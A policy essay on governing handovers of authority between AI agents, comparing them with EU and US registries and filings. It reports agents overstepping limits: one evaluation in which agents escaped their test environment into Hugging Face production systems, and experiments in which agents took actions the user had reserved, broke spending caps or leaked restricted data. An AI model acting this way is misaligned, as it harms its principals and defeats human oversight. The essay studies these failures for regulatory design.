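# Regulating AI agents through delegation chains instead of model registries

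## How AI agents hand authority to one another

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps, using tools, with limited human oversight. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment account can book a flight, not just answer questions about flights as a chatbot can. Agents also pass work to other agents, including agents that other companies run, and usually give them some permission to act, such as a login, access to a database or a right to spend money.

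Most government AI rules so far cover models, the systems that contain them and the companies that develop them. These rules use registries (official lists in which developers must enter their products) and filings (documents that developers must publish or submit). The spread of agents raises the question of whether governments should oversee the model or the passing of authority between agents.

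There is a fair case for regulating models. Few companies train the most capable ones, each model ends up in many products, and a fault caught before release doesn't reach any of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead treats the authority an agent holds when it acts as the thing to govern, and calls that authority "only as sound as the chain of handoffs that produced it". *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) adds that, in practice, no single provider controls what the whole workflow does once work crosses company lines.

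### A purchase in three handovers

Suppose a buyer at a manufacturer tells purchasing agent A to reorder parts for up to €10,000. A hands the search for a supplier to agent B, which a second company runs. B finds a supplier and hands the payment to agent C, which a third company runs, and C pays the supplier.

In a handover, a person or agent passes a task, and the authority to carry it out, to another agent. The purchase involves three handovers: from the buyer to A, from A to B, and from B to C. Together they form a delegation chain, which runs from the principal to the agent that finally acts. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Here it is the manufacturer, whose employee typed the instruction. B and C are sub-agents because each received its task and authority from another agent. The buyer chose only A and may never learn that B and C exist. The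 instruction does not make clear whether B, whose job was to search, could bring in another agent to pay.

A Google tutorial for developers gives an ordinary example of delegation, in which a "purchasing concierge" places a user's order through separate burger-seller and pizza-seller agents.

Each agent in the chain has two main parts, a language model and a program around it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, describes how they work together. The program sends the model the instruction and any other information it has. The model returns text indicating which tool it has chosen. A tool is any outside service the agent can call, such as a search engine or a payment system. The program calls the tool, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the loop until the task ends.

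Two details in that draft matter for regulation. First, a tool may itself be an AI agent, so a program that calls what looks like ordinary software may be handing authority to another agent. Second, an agent gets permission to act by showing a credential, which is a digital proof such as an access token. The draft says the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, in case someone tricks it into revealing them. Under this rule, permission belongs to the running agent rather than the model.

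A credential's scope defines which actions it permits, on which resources, up to what amount, and until when. The buyer's intended scope is easy to write down: A may order and pay for these parts from the manufacturer's account, up to €10,000, for this one reorder.

### One handover, step by step

Agents from different companies need a common format for these handovers. One such format is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Under A2A, the last handover in the purchase, from B to C, would go roughly as follows.

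B has found the parts for €9,400 and begins the handoff by writing a request to pay the supplier that amount. An A2A message has no field that names the operation the sender wants. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the receiving agent has to infer the operation from the content. A security check at the boundary between the two companies therefore has no named action to compare with a list of permitted ones.

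B must also choose which agent to ask. Agents describe themselves in an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists who the agent is, what it can do and how to authenticate to it. The card can carry a digital signature, which lets B confirm that the card came from the web domain it names. According to Ghumare, A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. B can therefore pick C without knowing which model C runs on, and a regulator's approval of that model would not help B unless someone put the approval on the card.

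Under the 2025 version of Google's A2A specification, the calling agent attached a credential to every request, but the protocol did not cover how to obtain one. According to an article on O'Reilly's site, whose author is developing his own protocol for this problem, agents in longer chains tend to either reuse the original token or have none. If A had passed B a token for the manufacturer's payment account and B forwarded it, C could do everything that A could do. If B forwarded nothing, C would pay through its own standing access, and the payment would include no record of the buyer's decision.

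The same article describes a tidier arrangement with a payer, a bookkeeper and a bank. Only the agent that moves the money needs authority over the account, while the agent in the middle just has to show that its request came from somebody entitled to make it. By this reasoning, B should never have been able to pay for anything. Kasselman and colleagues likewise warn against tools that forward the tokens they receive, and recommend exchanging them for new ones. Both pieces of advice rest on the principle of attenuation, the rule that each handover may pass on only the same scope or less.

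C then calls a payment service, which checks the credential and moves the money. If the step exceeds C's authority, A2A version 1.0 lets C pause and ask for more. B can then pause its own task, and A can do the same, until the request reaches the buyer. This is useful, but the specification does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. It leaves those decisions to whoever builds the agents, issues the credentials or writes an extension. AGNTCY, an open-source project, has an interest in pointing out this gap because it promotes an identity tool meant to fill part of it, but the clause it quotes from the specification is explicit.

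Finally, C marks the task as completed and returns a receipt to B, B reports to A, and A tells the buyer that the parts are on their way. Each party hears only from its immediate neighbour. A2A does not describe what an agent does internally, including any calls it makes to other agents, so the buyer could receive an accurate report that mentions neither B nor C.

### Being able to act and being permitted to act

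C may well be able to pay €40,000, since its software works, the account holds the money and the payment service accepts its token. Whether C is permitted to pay depends on a sentence that the buyer typed to a different agent.

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu's early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, is based on the distinction between being able to do something and being entitled to do it. Employees generally understand that having the key to the safe does not entitle them to open it, and rules, professional norms and accountability hold them to that. Software has only the checks that someone has built. Where those checks are missing or incomplete, systems act up to the limit of their capabilities.

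The buyer's €10,000 limit is first written in prose, which a payment service cannot enforce. Somebody has to turn it into a setting or a credential, and this loses some of the buyer's meaning. A credential may permit a class of actions, such as payments from this account, without including the purposes and conditions the buyer had in mind. Every technical check can then succeed even though the payment falls outside what the buyer allowed. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) describe a traveller who pastes a credit card number into an agent's instructions and tells it to stick to a budget. This relies entirely on the agent behaving well, so they would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit itself.

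The distinction also shows the limits of rules about authority. An agent can stay within its scope and still cause harm because the principal set the scope badly. If C pays €9,400 for the wrong bolts, it may have broken no limit. An agent can also bypass permission. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, agents with a legitimate task exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AGNTCY concludes that authority should belong to a task instead of an agent. That seems only partly right. Narrower credentials reduce the access an agent can get by requesting it, and they would limit the damage from credentials it picks up on the way, but they do not fix a software flaw that lets it bypass permission.

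### Five things a rule can attach to

"Regulating AI" can mean regulating any of several things. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes some of these: GPT-4 is a model, ChatGPT is a system that can run on different models, one user's chat session is an "instance", and the organisation that runs the system for users is its deployer. If instances are treated as part of the deployments they belong to, and the developer and the handover are added, a legislator can choose among five targets: the model, the system, the deployer, the developer and the handover of authority between agents.

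| Object | In the purchase | What a rule there can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model inside A, possibly the same one inside B and C | Tests for dangerous abilities before release |
| System | A as a finished product, with its program, tools and standing instructions | Technical documentation, built-in safeguards |
| Developer | The company that trained the model or built A | A published safety policy, incident reports |
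| Deployment | The manufacturer's use of A for purchasing | Human oversight, staff training, logs |
| Handover | Buyer to A, A to B, B to C | A limit on what passes, proof of who passed it, a way to withdraw it |

Under the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity, so the manufacturer is the deployer of A. Chan and colleagues instead use the word for the organisation that runs the system for others. They mention that deployers can form chains, as when one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third, but they leave this complication for future work.

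An official can list models, systems, developers and deployments in advance because they all exist before the buyer types anything, but handovers arise while the work is under way. Agent A may use agent B on Monday and a competitor of B on Tuesday, without anyone at the manufacturer having to decide on the change. The most obvious practical objection to regulating handovers is that they far outnumber models and developers. A rule requiring a form for each one would be unworkable, and any realistic rule has to operate through the software that makes the handover.

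A rule about one object does not make rules about the others redundant. If C overpays because its model misread a decimal point, the fault lies in the model or the system, and better tests might have caught it. But C could also overpay because B passed on a token without the €10,000 limit, even if all three agents had passed all their tests.

### Where the idea of a chain comes from

Agency law, which governs relationships in which one party acts on another's behalf and under that party's control, already has rules on sub-agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes them, drawing on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of US common law. By default, an agent may not appoint a sub-agent. It may do so only if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has conveyed, that the principal consents, or if an emergency forces it to protect the principal's interests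 when it cannot reach the principal. An agent that appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for the sub-agent's conduct. Under these rules, A would have needed some sign of the manufacturer's consent before bringing in B.

The rules of agency law apply to AI agents only by analogy. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the programs cannot be agents in the legal sense. Kolt therefore uses agency law to analyze AI agents but doubts that it can provide a complete answer.

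Computer scientists worked on the same structure from the 1970s, for machines that share files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, used the word "propagation" for when someone with access to an object authorises someone else. It also described the "capability", an unforgeable ticket that lets its holder use the object it names. The capability is a clear ancestor of the access token. The tutorial used "principal" for the entity that received the authorisation, which can be confusing next to the legal term.

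Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, turned this into logic. They wrote *X* ⇒ *Y* for "*X* speaks for *Y*", meaning that anyone who hears a statement from *X* may treat it as coming from *Y*. Their handoff axiom reads:

(*Y* says (*X* ⇒ *Y*)) ⊃ (*X* ⇒ *Y*)

Under this rule, if *Y* declares that *X* speaks for it, then *X* does. The relation is also transitive, so if C speaks for B and B speaks for A, then C speaks for A, and the same is true of a chain of any length. The basic rule has no limits, so C could say anything that A could. The 1992 paper mentions a weaker version that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a particular file. The purchase would need a similar restriction to limit C to a single payment.

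The application to AI agents is recent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would tie an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Chan and colleagues gave each instance its own ID and suggested that, when one instance creates another, the new instance's ID should link back to its "ancestor". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argued that such links could be useful because an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents, and an ID could connect their activities to the agent that started the task.

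Those proposals label the agents. In January 2025, South and colleagues addressed the permission itself with "authenticated delegation", which lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which human the agent acts for, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. Research from 2026 goes further and describes the transfer of authority. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind define delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) represents the parties as points on a graph and each delegation as a line between two of them that carries goals, context, authority and accountability. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models each delegation on a contract, except that software evaluates the chain continuously while the agents are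 running to determine whether an agent may perform an action.

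## What today's AI registries and filings record

An official investigating a bad payment or an unfair hiring decision can start with what companies have already had to disclose. In the EU, that will be a public database of high-risk systems and a list of the most capable models. In California, New York and Illinois, it is a set of documents from a few large developers. None of these has a place to record a handover, although some come closer than others and a few of the gaps would be easy to fill.

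### The EU database, field by field

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems, which are those in a use or product that the Act lists. Some are safety components in products such as surgical robots. Others are used for purposes such as exam scoring, credit scoring and hiring, and the Act's EU database covers only this second group. Under *Article 71* of the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the database, and providers and some deployers enter the data. Most of the data is public and machine-readable.

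Providers must register a high-risk system before they put it on the market. They must also register a system that falls within a listed use but that they judge exempt because it poses no significant risk, such as one that does only a narrow procedural task. *Article 49* also requires public authorities and anyone acting for them to register their own use of a high-risk system. Private deployers, such as the manufacturer in the purchasing example, have no such duty. A recital reproduced by Springlex allows them to register voluntarily, but most have little apparent reason to do so.

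Annex VIII of the Act lists the fields. EU lawmakers shortened the annex in July 2026, and the table below follows the current text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| Field | High-risk system: provider files 13 items | System judged exempt: provider files 7 | Public authority's use: deployer files 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the company or authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
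| Person submitting on its behalf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which system it is | Trade name and a traceable reference | Trade name and a traceable reference | Link to the provider's entry |
| Intended purpose | Yes, with "components and functions supported" | Yes | No |
| Inputs and operating logic | Brief description | No | No |
| Legal condition for the exemption | No | Yes | No |
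| Status (on the market, withdrawn, recalled) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside assessor's certificate (2 items: details and a copy) | If there is one | No | No |
| EU countries where the system is available | Yes | No | No |
| Declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Link to more information | Optional | No | No |
| Summaries of impact assessments (2 items: fundamental rights and data protection) | No | No | Yes |

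Three of the provider's thirteen fields come close to describing a delegation chain: the components and functions, the operating logic, and the instructions for use. A provider could mention in any of them that its hiring agent calls agents run by other companies, but no field is specifically for that. The phrase about components could refer either to the parts of the system or to the parts of a customer's business that the system supports.

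Entries have no fields for the system's language model, tools, credentials, spending limit or permission to bring in sub-agents. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but each entry describes a product. If agent A in the purchase replaces B with a competitor, A's name, purpose and status stay the same, so its provider has nothing to update.

The entry for an exempt system contains even less. In an early version of the amendments, the Commission proposed dropping registration of these systems altogether. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, this pleased industry and worried civil society groups, who saw a loophole. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the registration but removed two of the nine fields: a short summary of why the provider thinks the system is exempt, and the list of countries where it is available. The provider still has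 to write down its full reasoning, which a national authority can request, but an official browsing the database will see only which exemption the provider chose.

The database has a separate, non-public section for police, migration and border authorities. Its entries for high-risk systems also omit the operating logic, so even officials with access see less information there than in the rest of the database.

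The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to describe interactions with other systems, but in their technical documentation rather than in the database. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, includes the list of what this documentation must contain. The provider has to describe how its system interacts, or can be used to interact, with other AI systems that are not part of it, as well as any third-party tools and pre-trained systems it used in development. This is the closest the Act comes to a record of possible handovers. The documentation stays in the provider's files, and although it describes what the product could connect to, it doesn't record which agents the product called on a given day or what authority it gave them.

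### The list of the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The most capable count as models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it current.

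The Act prescribes fields for the database but not for this list, and the two are not linked. A system's entry in the database doesn't name its model, so an official who knows that a model has a dangerous flaw cannot look up which registered systems run on it.

### Which agents would have to register

Most AI agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, but whether one is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not on its being an agent. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has written in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

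Many agents are general tools that a customer could use for purchasing one day and hiring the next. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), released for comment in May, are supposed to help classify such tools. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft treats a general-purpose system as potentially high-risk, and the decision depends on its instructions, documentation and marketing. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that human involvement doesn't remove the high-risk label, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A vendor therefore can't avoid registration by adding a button for a manager to approve each hiring shortlist. The draft is not binding, and the Commission planned to revise it after the consultation.

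This test works reasonably well when a person chooses a product for a purpose, but it is harder to apply to sub-agents. Suppose B's provider sells it as a general tool for sorting documents and never mentions recruitment. A then sends it 300 CVs and asks for the best ten. B is now doing high-risk work that its provider did not intend and nobody at the manufacturer decided on. Article 25, on duties along the supply chain, can make a company the provider of a system if it repurposes that system for a high-risk use, but it does not address repurposing by an agent.

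The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. A body that wants to assess agents will apply under a code for "other emerging AI technologies". The code describes what the assessor is competent to do and doesn't appear in the database entry.

### When registration starts

The European Union's amending regulation postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

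The amendments did not postpone Article 49, which requires registration, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records the duty as formally applying from 2 August 2026. However, in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, Henning (2026) reported for the news site Euractiv that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027, and that companies might still be legally required to register in the meantime.

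That duty seems to have almost no practical effect. Lawmakers did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Read literally, the Act has required providers to register high-risk systems since August 2026, even though the test for identifying those systems is not yet in force and the database is unfinished.

Many systems may never enter the database. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* expect companies to rush risky systems onto the market before late 2027 to benefit from this. Whether the Act covers an older agent will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. A hiring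 agent released in early 2027 could have a new language model and different sub-agents by 2029, and it isn't obvious whether either change would require it to be registered.

### What the American states collect

People sometimes describe the state laws on advanced AI as registries of models. They are closer to reporting duties for a few large companies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

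New York's law has similar definitions and a similar structure. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), gives 1 January 2027 as its start date. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an official can expect to receive or read the following:

- **The safety framework.** A large developer has to cover ten subjects, including how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased models and how it manages risks from its own internal use of them.
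- **A report for each new model.** It covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, with contact details for the developer. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.
- **Incident reports.** These are due within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They state the date, why the incident qualifies, what happened in brief, and whether it involved internal use.
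- **Summaries of internal-use risks.** A large developer sends these confidentially, every three months unless it agrees on another schedule with the state.
- **A disclosure statement.** No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one.

The disclosure statement is the one part of the law that resembles a registry, but it registers companies rather than models. It lists the developer's business names, addresses, main owners and three people officials can contact. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes. It doesn't have to list the developer's models, the products built on them or the customers using them. The state office can prescribe the form and require further information, so it might be able to add a list of models without new legislation. Adding handovers would be much harder to justify, since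 the developer that files the statement usually isn't a party to them.

"Deploy" has a different meaning in these laws than in the EU's. In New York, a developer deploys a model by making it available to somebody else, whereas in the EU the deployer is the user. A New York report on a newly deployed model therefore covers the model's release and contains nothing about the manufacturer or any other user.

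New York's legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. But the risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that pays a supplier €40,000 instead of €9,400 falls far below that threshold. A thousand such mistakes at unrelated companies would not count together unless somebody could show that they formed one incident. The law also makes it reportable when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm occurs.

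The public will see much less than officials do, because incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly reports starting in 2028.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also starts in 2027, according to The Paypers. Its main addition is annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require them. The audits could make the developers' other filings more reliable, but they don't extend to the companies that run agents built on the developers' models.

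None of the three laws creates a register of deployments, and no state appears to require private companies to register theirs. Some states keep inventories of the AI systems they use themselves. Connecticut, for example, publishes a yearly inventory of its agencies' AI systems under a 2023 law. Like the part of the EU database that covers public authorities, this inventory leaves out private companies' use of AI.

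The EU will register certain AI systems and some public uses of them, and it lists certain models. New York registers companies. The remaining records are paperwork from developers, mostly about risks far larger than those of a single purchase. The premise that governments already register models, and could register handovers instead, therefore needs correcting.

### Two chains seen from a regulator's desk

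The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include purchasing, the task that A, B and C shared in the first example. A's provider therefore doesn't have to register A or file an exemption, because exemptions are only for systems that fall within a listed use.

Now suppose the manufacturer is hiring a technician. Its recruiter tells A, now a recruitment agent, to find five people to interview. A delegates the ranking of CVs to B, and B delegates the booking of interviews to C. As before, a different company runs each agent. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so A's provider must register A and fill in all thirteen items. B's provider must do the same if it offers B for recruitment, but not if it sells B as a general document sorter. C only books appointments, so if its provider offers it for recruitment, the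 provider could judge C exempt as a system for a narrow procedural task and file the seven items.

For the state laws, we assume that all three agents run on a frontier model from a large developer that does business in all three states.

| Source | The purchase | The hiring decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | Nothing | Separate entries for A, perhaps B and perhaps C, with no link between them and no mention of the manufacturer |
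| EU list of models with systemic risk | The name of the model, but not its connection to A, B or C | The same |
| California, SB 53 | The model developer's safety framework and model report | The same |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar documents, plus the developer's addresses, owners and contacts | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar documents, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The same |

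The EU database does best in the hiring case, but even there it wouldn't show the official that the three agents had worked together. If an applicant complained that B had ranked people by age, the official could find B's provider and ask for its technical documentation. But the official would first need to learn from the manufacturer that A was involved, then from A's provider that A had called B, and the manufacturer may not know that B exists.

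If the manufacturer were a city council, it would have to register its use of A and summarise its assessment of the effects on people's rights. Its entry would link to A's entry. It would not have to mention B or C unless it had chosen to use them itself.

### The criticism that the Act governs artefacts

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give the most developed argument that gaps like these follow from the Act's design. They call the Act's approach "artifact-centric" because it governs discrete models and systems, roughly as product-safety law governs toasters. In their view, this approach depends on three assumptions: that a system can be clearly delimited when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the people involved have clear and separate roles. They think these assumptions may work for much conventional AI but break down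 easily for agents.

The hiring example raises doubts about all three. A's abilities depend partly on B and C, so its boundary is unclear. Its risks change when it switches to another sub-agent. Each company knows about its own part but little about the others'. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen existing information gaps between companies that make models, companies that build systems and companies that use them.

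Their main example is a vending machine that Anthropic let its model Claude run as a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did considerably better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran a shop at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The registry entries for these two placements would have been identical.

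That is good evidence that an agent's setting matters, but weaker evidence for regulating handovers, because customers seem to have caused much of the trouble by talking the agent into bad deals. A perfect record of what the chief executive agent delegated to the shopkeeper would not have prevented those deals. A minimum price built into the shopkeeper's authority, or a better model, might have.

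The criticism also applies more to the database than to the Act as a whole. The technical documentation covers interactions with other systems, as described above. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems, and providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after sale. The drafters therefore expected systems to affect each other, but they did not require any record of one system giving another the authority to act.

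### What a registry can do that a chain cannot

A chain record helps an official work backwards from a harmful payment or decision. Registries are more useful when the starting point is a faulty product, and recalls are the clearest example. If B turns out to reject older applicants, its provider has to change B's status in the database, where anyone can see it. The entry also lists the countries where B is available, so the Commission knows which national authorities to alert. Somebody working only from chains would have to find B in the records of every company that had used it, including companies that did so unknowingly through another agent. Entries for exempt systems lost the list of countries in July, so it is harder to know which authorities to alert when a provider has wrongly called its system exempt.

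A registry could also help with flaws that many products share, such as a model's tendency to misread decimal points. The model's developer can fix that once for everyone. The EU's model list identifies the developer, but its database can't be used to find the affected products because it doesn't record which model each one uses. Adding a field for the model would solve most of the problem at little cost, and would be worthwhile even if nobody ever regulates chains.

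The database also allows public scrutiny. Journalists, unions and rejected applicants have no right to see a company's internal records, but they will be able to search the database by keyword. EU lawmakers gave public accountability as a reason for keeping exempt systems in it. The European Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" on the front page of its prototype, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*. The database won't be that comprehensive, since private deployers don't have to register and systems outside the listed uses don't appear. It could still show fairly well which high-risk products are for sale and which public bodies use them.

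Rules about models and developers also give officials someone to question. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission could do this without first reconstructing what each agent had passed to the next, although how far it can follow up depends on the staff of its AI Office. Proposals to register individual agents would extend this approach but would still not establish what each agent had permission to do.

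Model providers already work on some agent risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary and explains how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Providers that sign it must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. They should consider whether the model can use tools, plan ahead and evade oversight, whether it has access to other AI systems, and whether it tends to collude with them. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which the Act itself covers relatively little.

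These assessments could identify a model that readily shares credentials or helps other agents hide their actions, before anyone builds a purchasing agent on it. They are less useful once the model is inside A. The provider can test how the model behaves when another agent asks it for more access than a task needs, but usually won't know that a particular manufacturer gave A a payment token with no upper limit, or that A passed the token on to B.

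## Whether handovers between agents cause harm that registries miss

Registries and filings leave out handovers, but this matters only if handovers cause harm that an official entry could not have prevented. Any case can be tested by asking whether an entry for the model, system or company would have changed the outcome, and whether a rule on handovers would have. Such a rule would limit the scope an agent can receive, require proof of who passed it on, and let somebody withdraw it. The answers vary a good deal between cases, and sometimes neither measure would have changed the outcome.

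### Five ways a handover can go wrong

The purchase of parts for up to €10,000, which ran from agent A through B to C, could fail in at least five ways.

- **Scope grows.** A gives B its own payment token because that is easier than requesting a narrower one. B only had to find a supplier but can now spend the manufacturer's money.
- **The original instruction gets lost.** The buyer asks for a quote and adds that nobody should order until she approves it. A tells B to "arrange the parts", and B orders them.
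- **A less privileged agent misleads a more privileged one.** B has no access to the bank account, so it asks C to pay an invoice. C assumes that the manufacturer approved it and pays. Security engineers call an agent in C's position a "confused deputy".
- **Permitted actions combine into a forbidden result.** A splits the order among three suppliers, and three payment agents each pay €4,000. Each payment is within the limit, but the total is €12,000.
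- **Nobody knows who took part.** The parts never arrive. The manufacturer knows about A, and A's records name B, but B's company kept no record of C.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe two ways that tracing responsibility for harm can fail. Investigators may be unable to work out which agent caused the harm, or they may find the agent but not the person or organisation that authorised it. Sometimes there is no single culprit because the harm came from many steps that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues also warn about sub-agents that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

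*SoK* (2026), a survey of security research, describes the recurring failure as "the loss of origin, purpose, or scope along the delegation chain". Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents don't catch such losses because a model generally complies with a request unless it triggers a safety filter. Each agent in a long chain may therefore pass on a small misunderstanding without questioning it. This explanation is theoretical, and Tomašev and colleagues did not measure the effect.

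### What experiments have measured

Early research looked at whether teams of agents could do the work at all. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts examine how seven popular multi-agent frameworks handled more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 types of failure, and failure rates ran from 41% to 86.7%. These rates come from models that are now old, and they measure how often agents failed to complete a task, such as writing a working program, not how often they exceeded their authority.

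Several experiments from 2026 measure authority directly. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the chain, because it keeps the tasks and models the same and changes how the agents are organised. In each of its 600 office tasks, a user asks for some work but reserves other actions for later approval, and nobody attacks or tricks the agents. In one task, the agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch but must not pay anyone, although they have access to the payment tool.

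Across five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in an average of 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. Teams in which supervisor agents divided the work and handed it down did so in 11.7%, and their rate rose from 2.7% with one level of hierarchy to 19.8% with three. The supervised teams also finished 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other arrangements, so companies have a good reason to use them.

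The networks of equal agents also passed work to each other and caused very little trouble, so handovers themselves don't seem to be the problem. Xu and colleagues think the difference comes from what the acting agent sees. An equal agent that receives the user's request works from it directly, while a worker under a supervisor gets the supervisor's version. More than seven in ten of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handover. Deeper hierarchies involved more handovers and tool calls, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

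The choice of worker mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, weakened or dropped the user's restriction in 44.7% of tasks when it supervised copies of itself and worked alongside them, but in the supervised teams the copies carried out reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the supervisor but gave the work to a cheaper model, that figure rose to 24.9%. Companies have a financial reason to build teams this way. Sol's registry entry would be the same in both cases, and tests of Sol alone would make the system look safe.

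Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, a study from Microsoft, LMU Munich and the University of Notre Dame, built small simulated workplaces and ran each with ten models. Three of them match failures on the list above:

- Five customer-service agents could each give a customer credit up to their own limit, while a shared cap applied to the total.
- A finance manager's informal support for a discount passed through several agents and records before one of them wrote to the customer. The question was whether the final email would wrongly describe the discount as approved or submitted for approval.
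- An agent passed questions to a specialist agent that had access to restricted data, on behalf of someone who was not entitled to see it.

In the workplace with restricted data, the specialist could check what the person asking was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. In 30 runs, salary information never reached the person, but performance ratings did in 21. The models may have decided what to share based on how sensitive the data seemed rather than who was asking.

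*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested what happens when agents have more access than their task requires. In one simulation, two agents were each assigned a different security incident to resolve before a deadline, but the software let either agent change both incidents. Kanchi then added a control that blocked each agent from acting on an incident it had not been assigned.

| Failure | What the researchers counted | Without a control | With a control |
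|---|---|---|---|
| Scope wider than the task | Kanchi: an agent interfered with the other's incident (three models) | 3, 27 and 24 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 for each model |
| Instruction lost | Ma and colleagues: the email misstated the discount's status | 38 of 150 runs | 3 of 20 |
| Privileged agent misled | Ma and colleagues: restricted data reached the wrong person | 70 of 90 runs | 0 of 20 |
| Permitted actions combine | Ma and colleagues: credits broke the shared cap | 47 of 60 runs | 0 of 20 |

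These are large improvements, but Ma and colleagues retested each repair with only one model, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. The repair for restricted data is the most relevant to delegation chains. It passed the requester's permissions along with the task, and the specialist's answers stayed within them.

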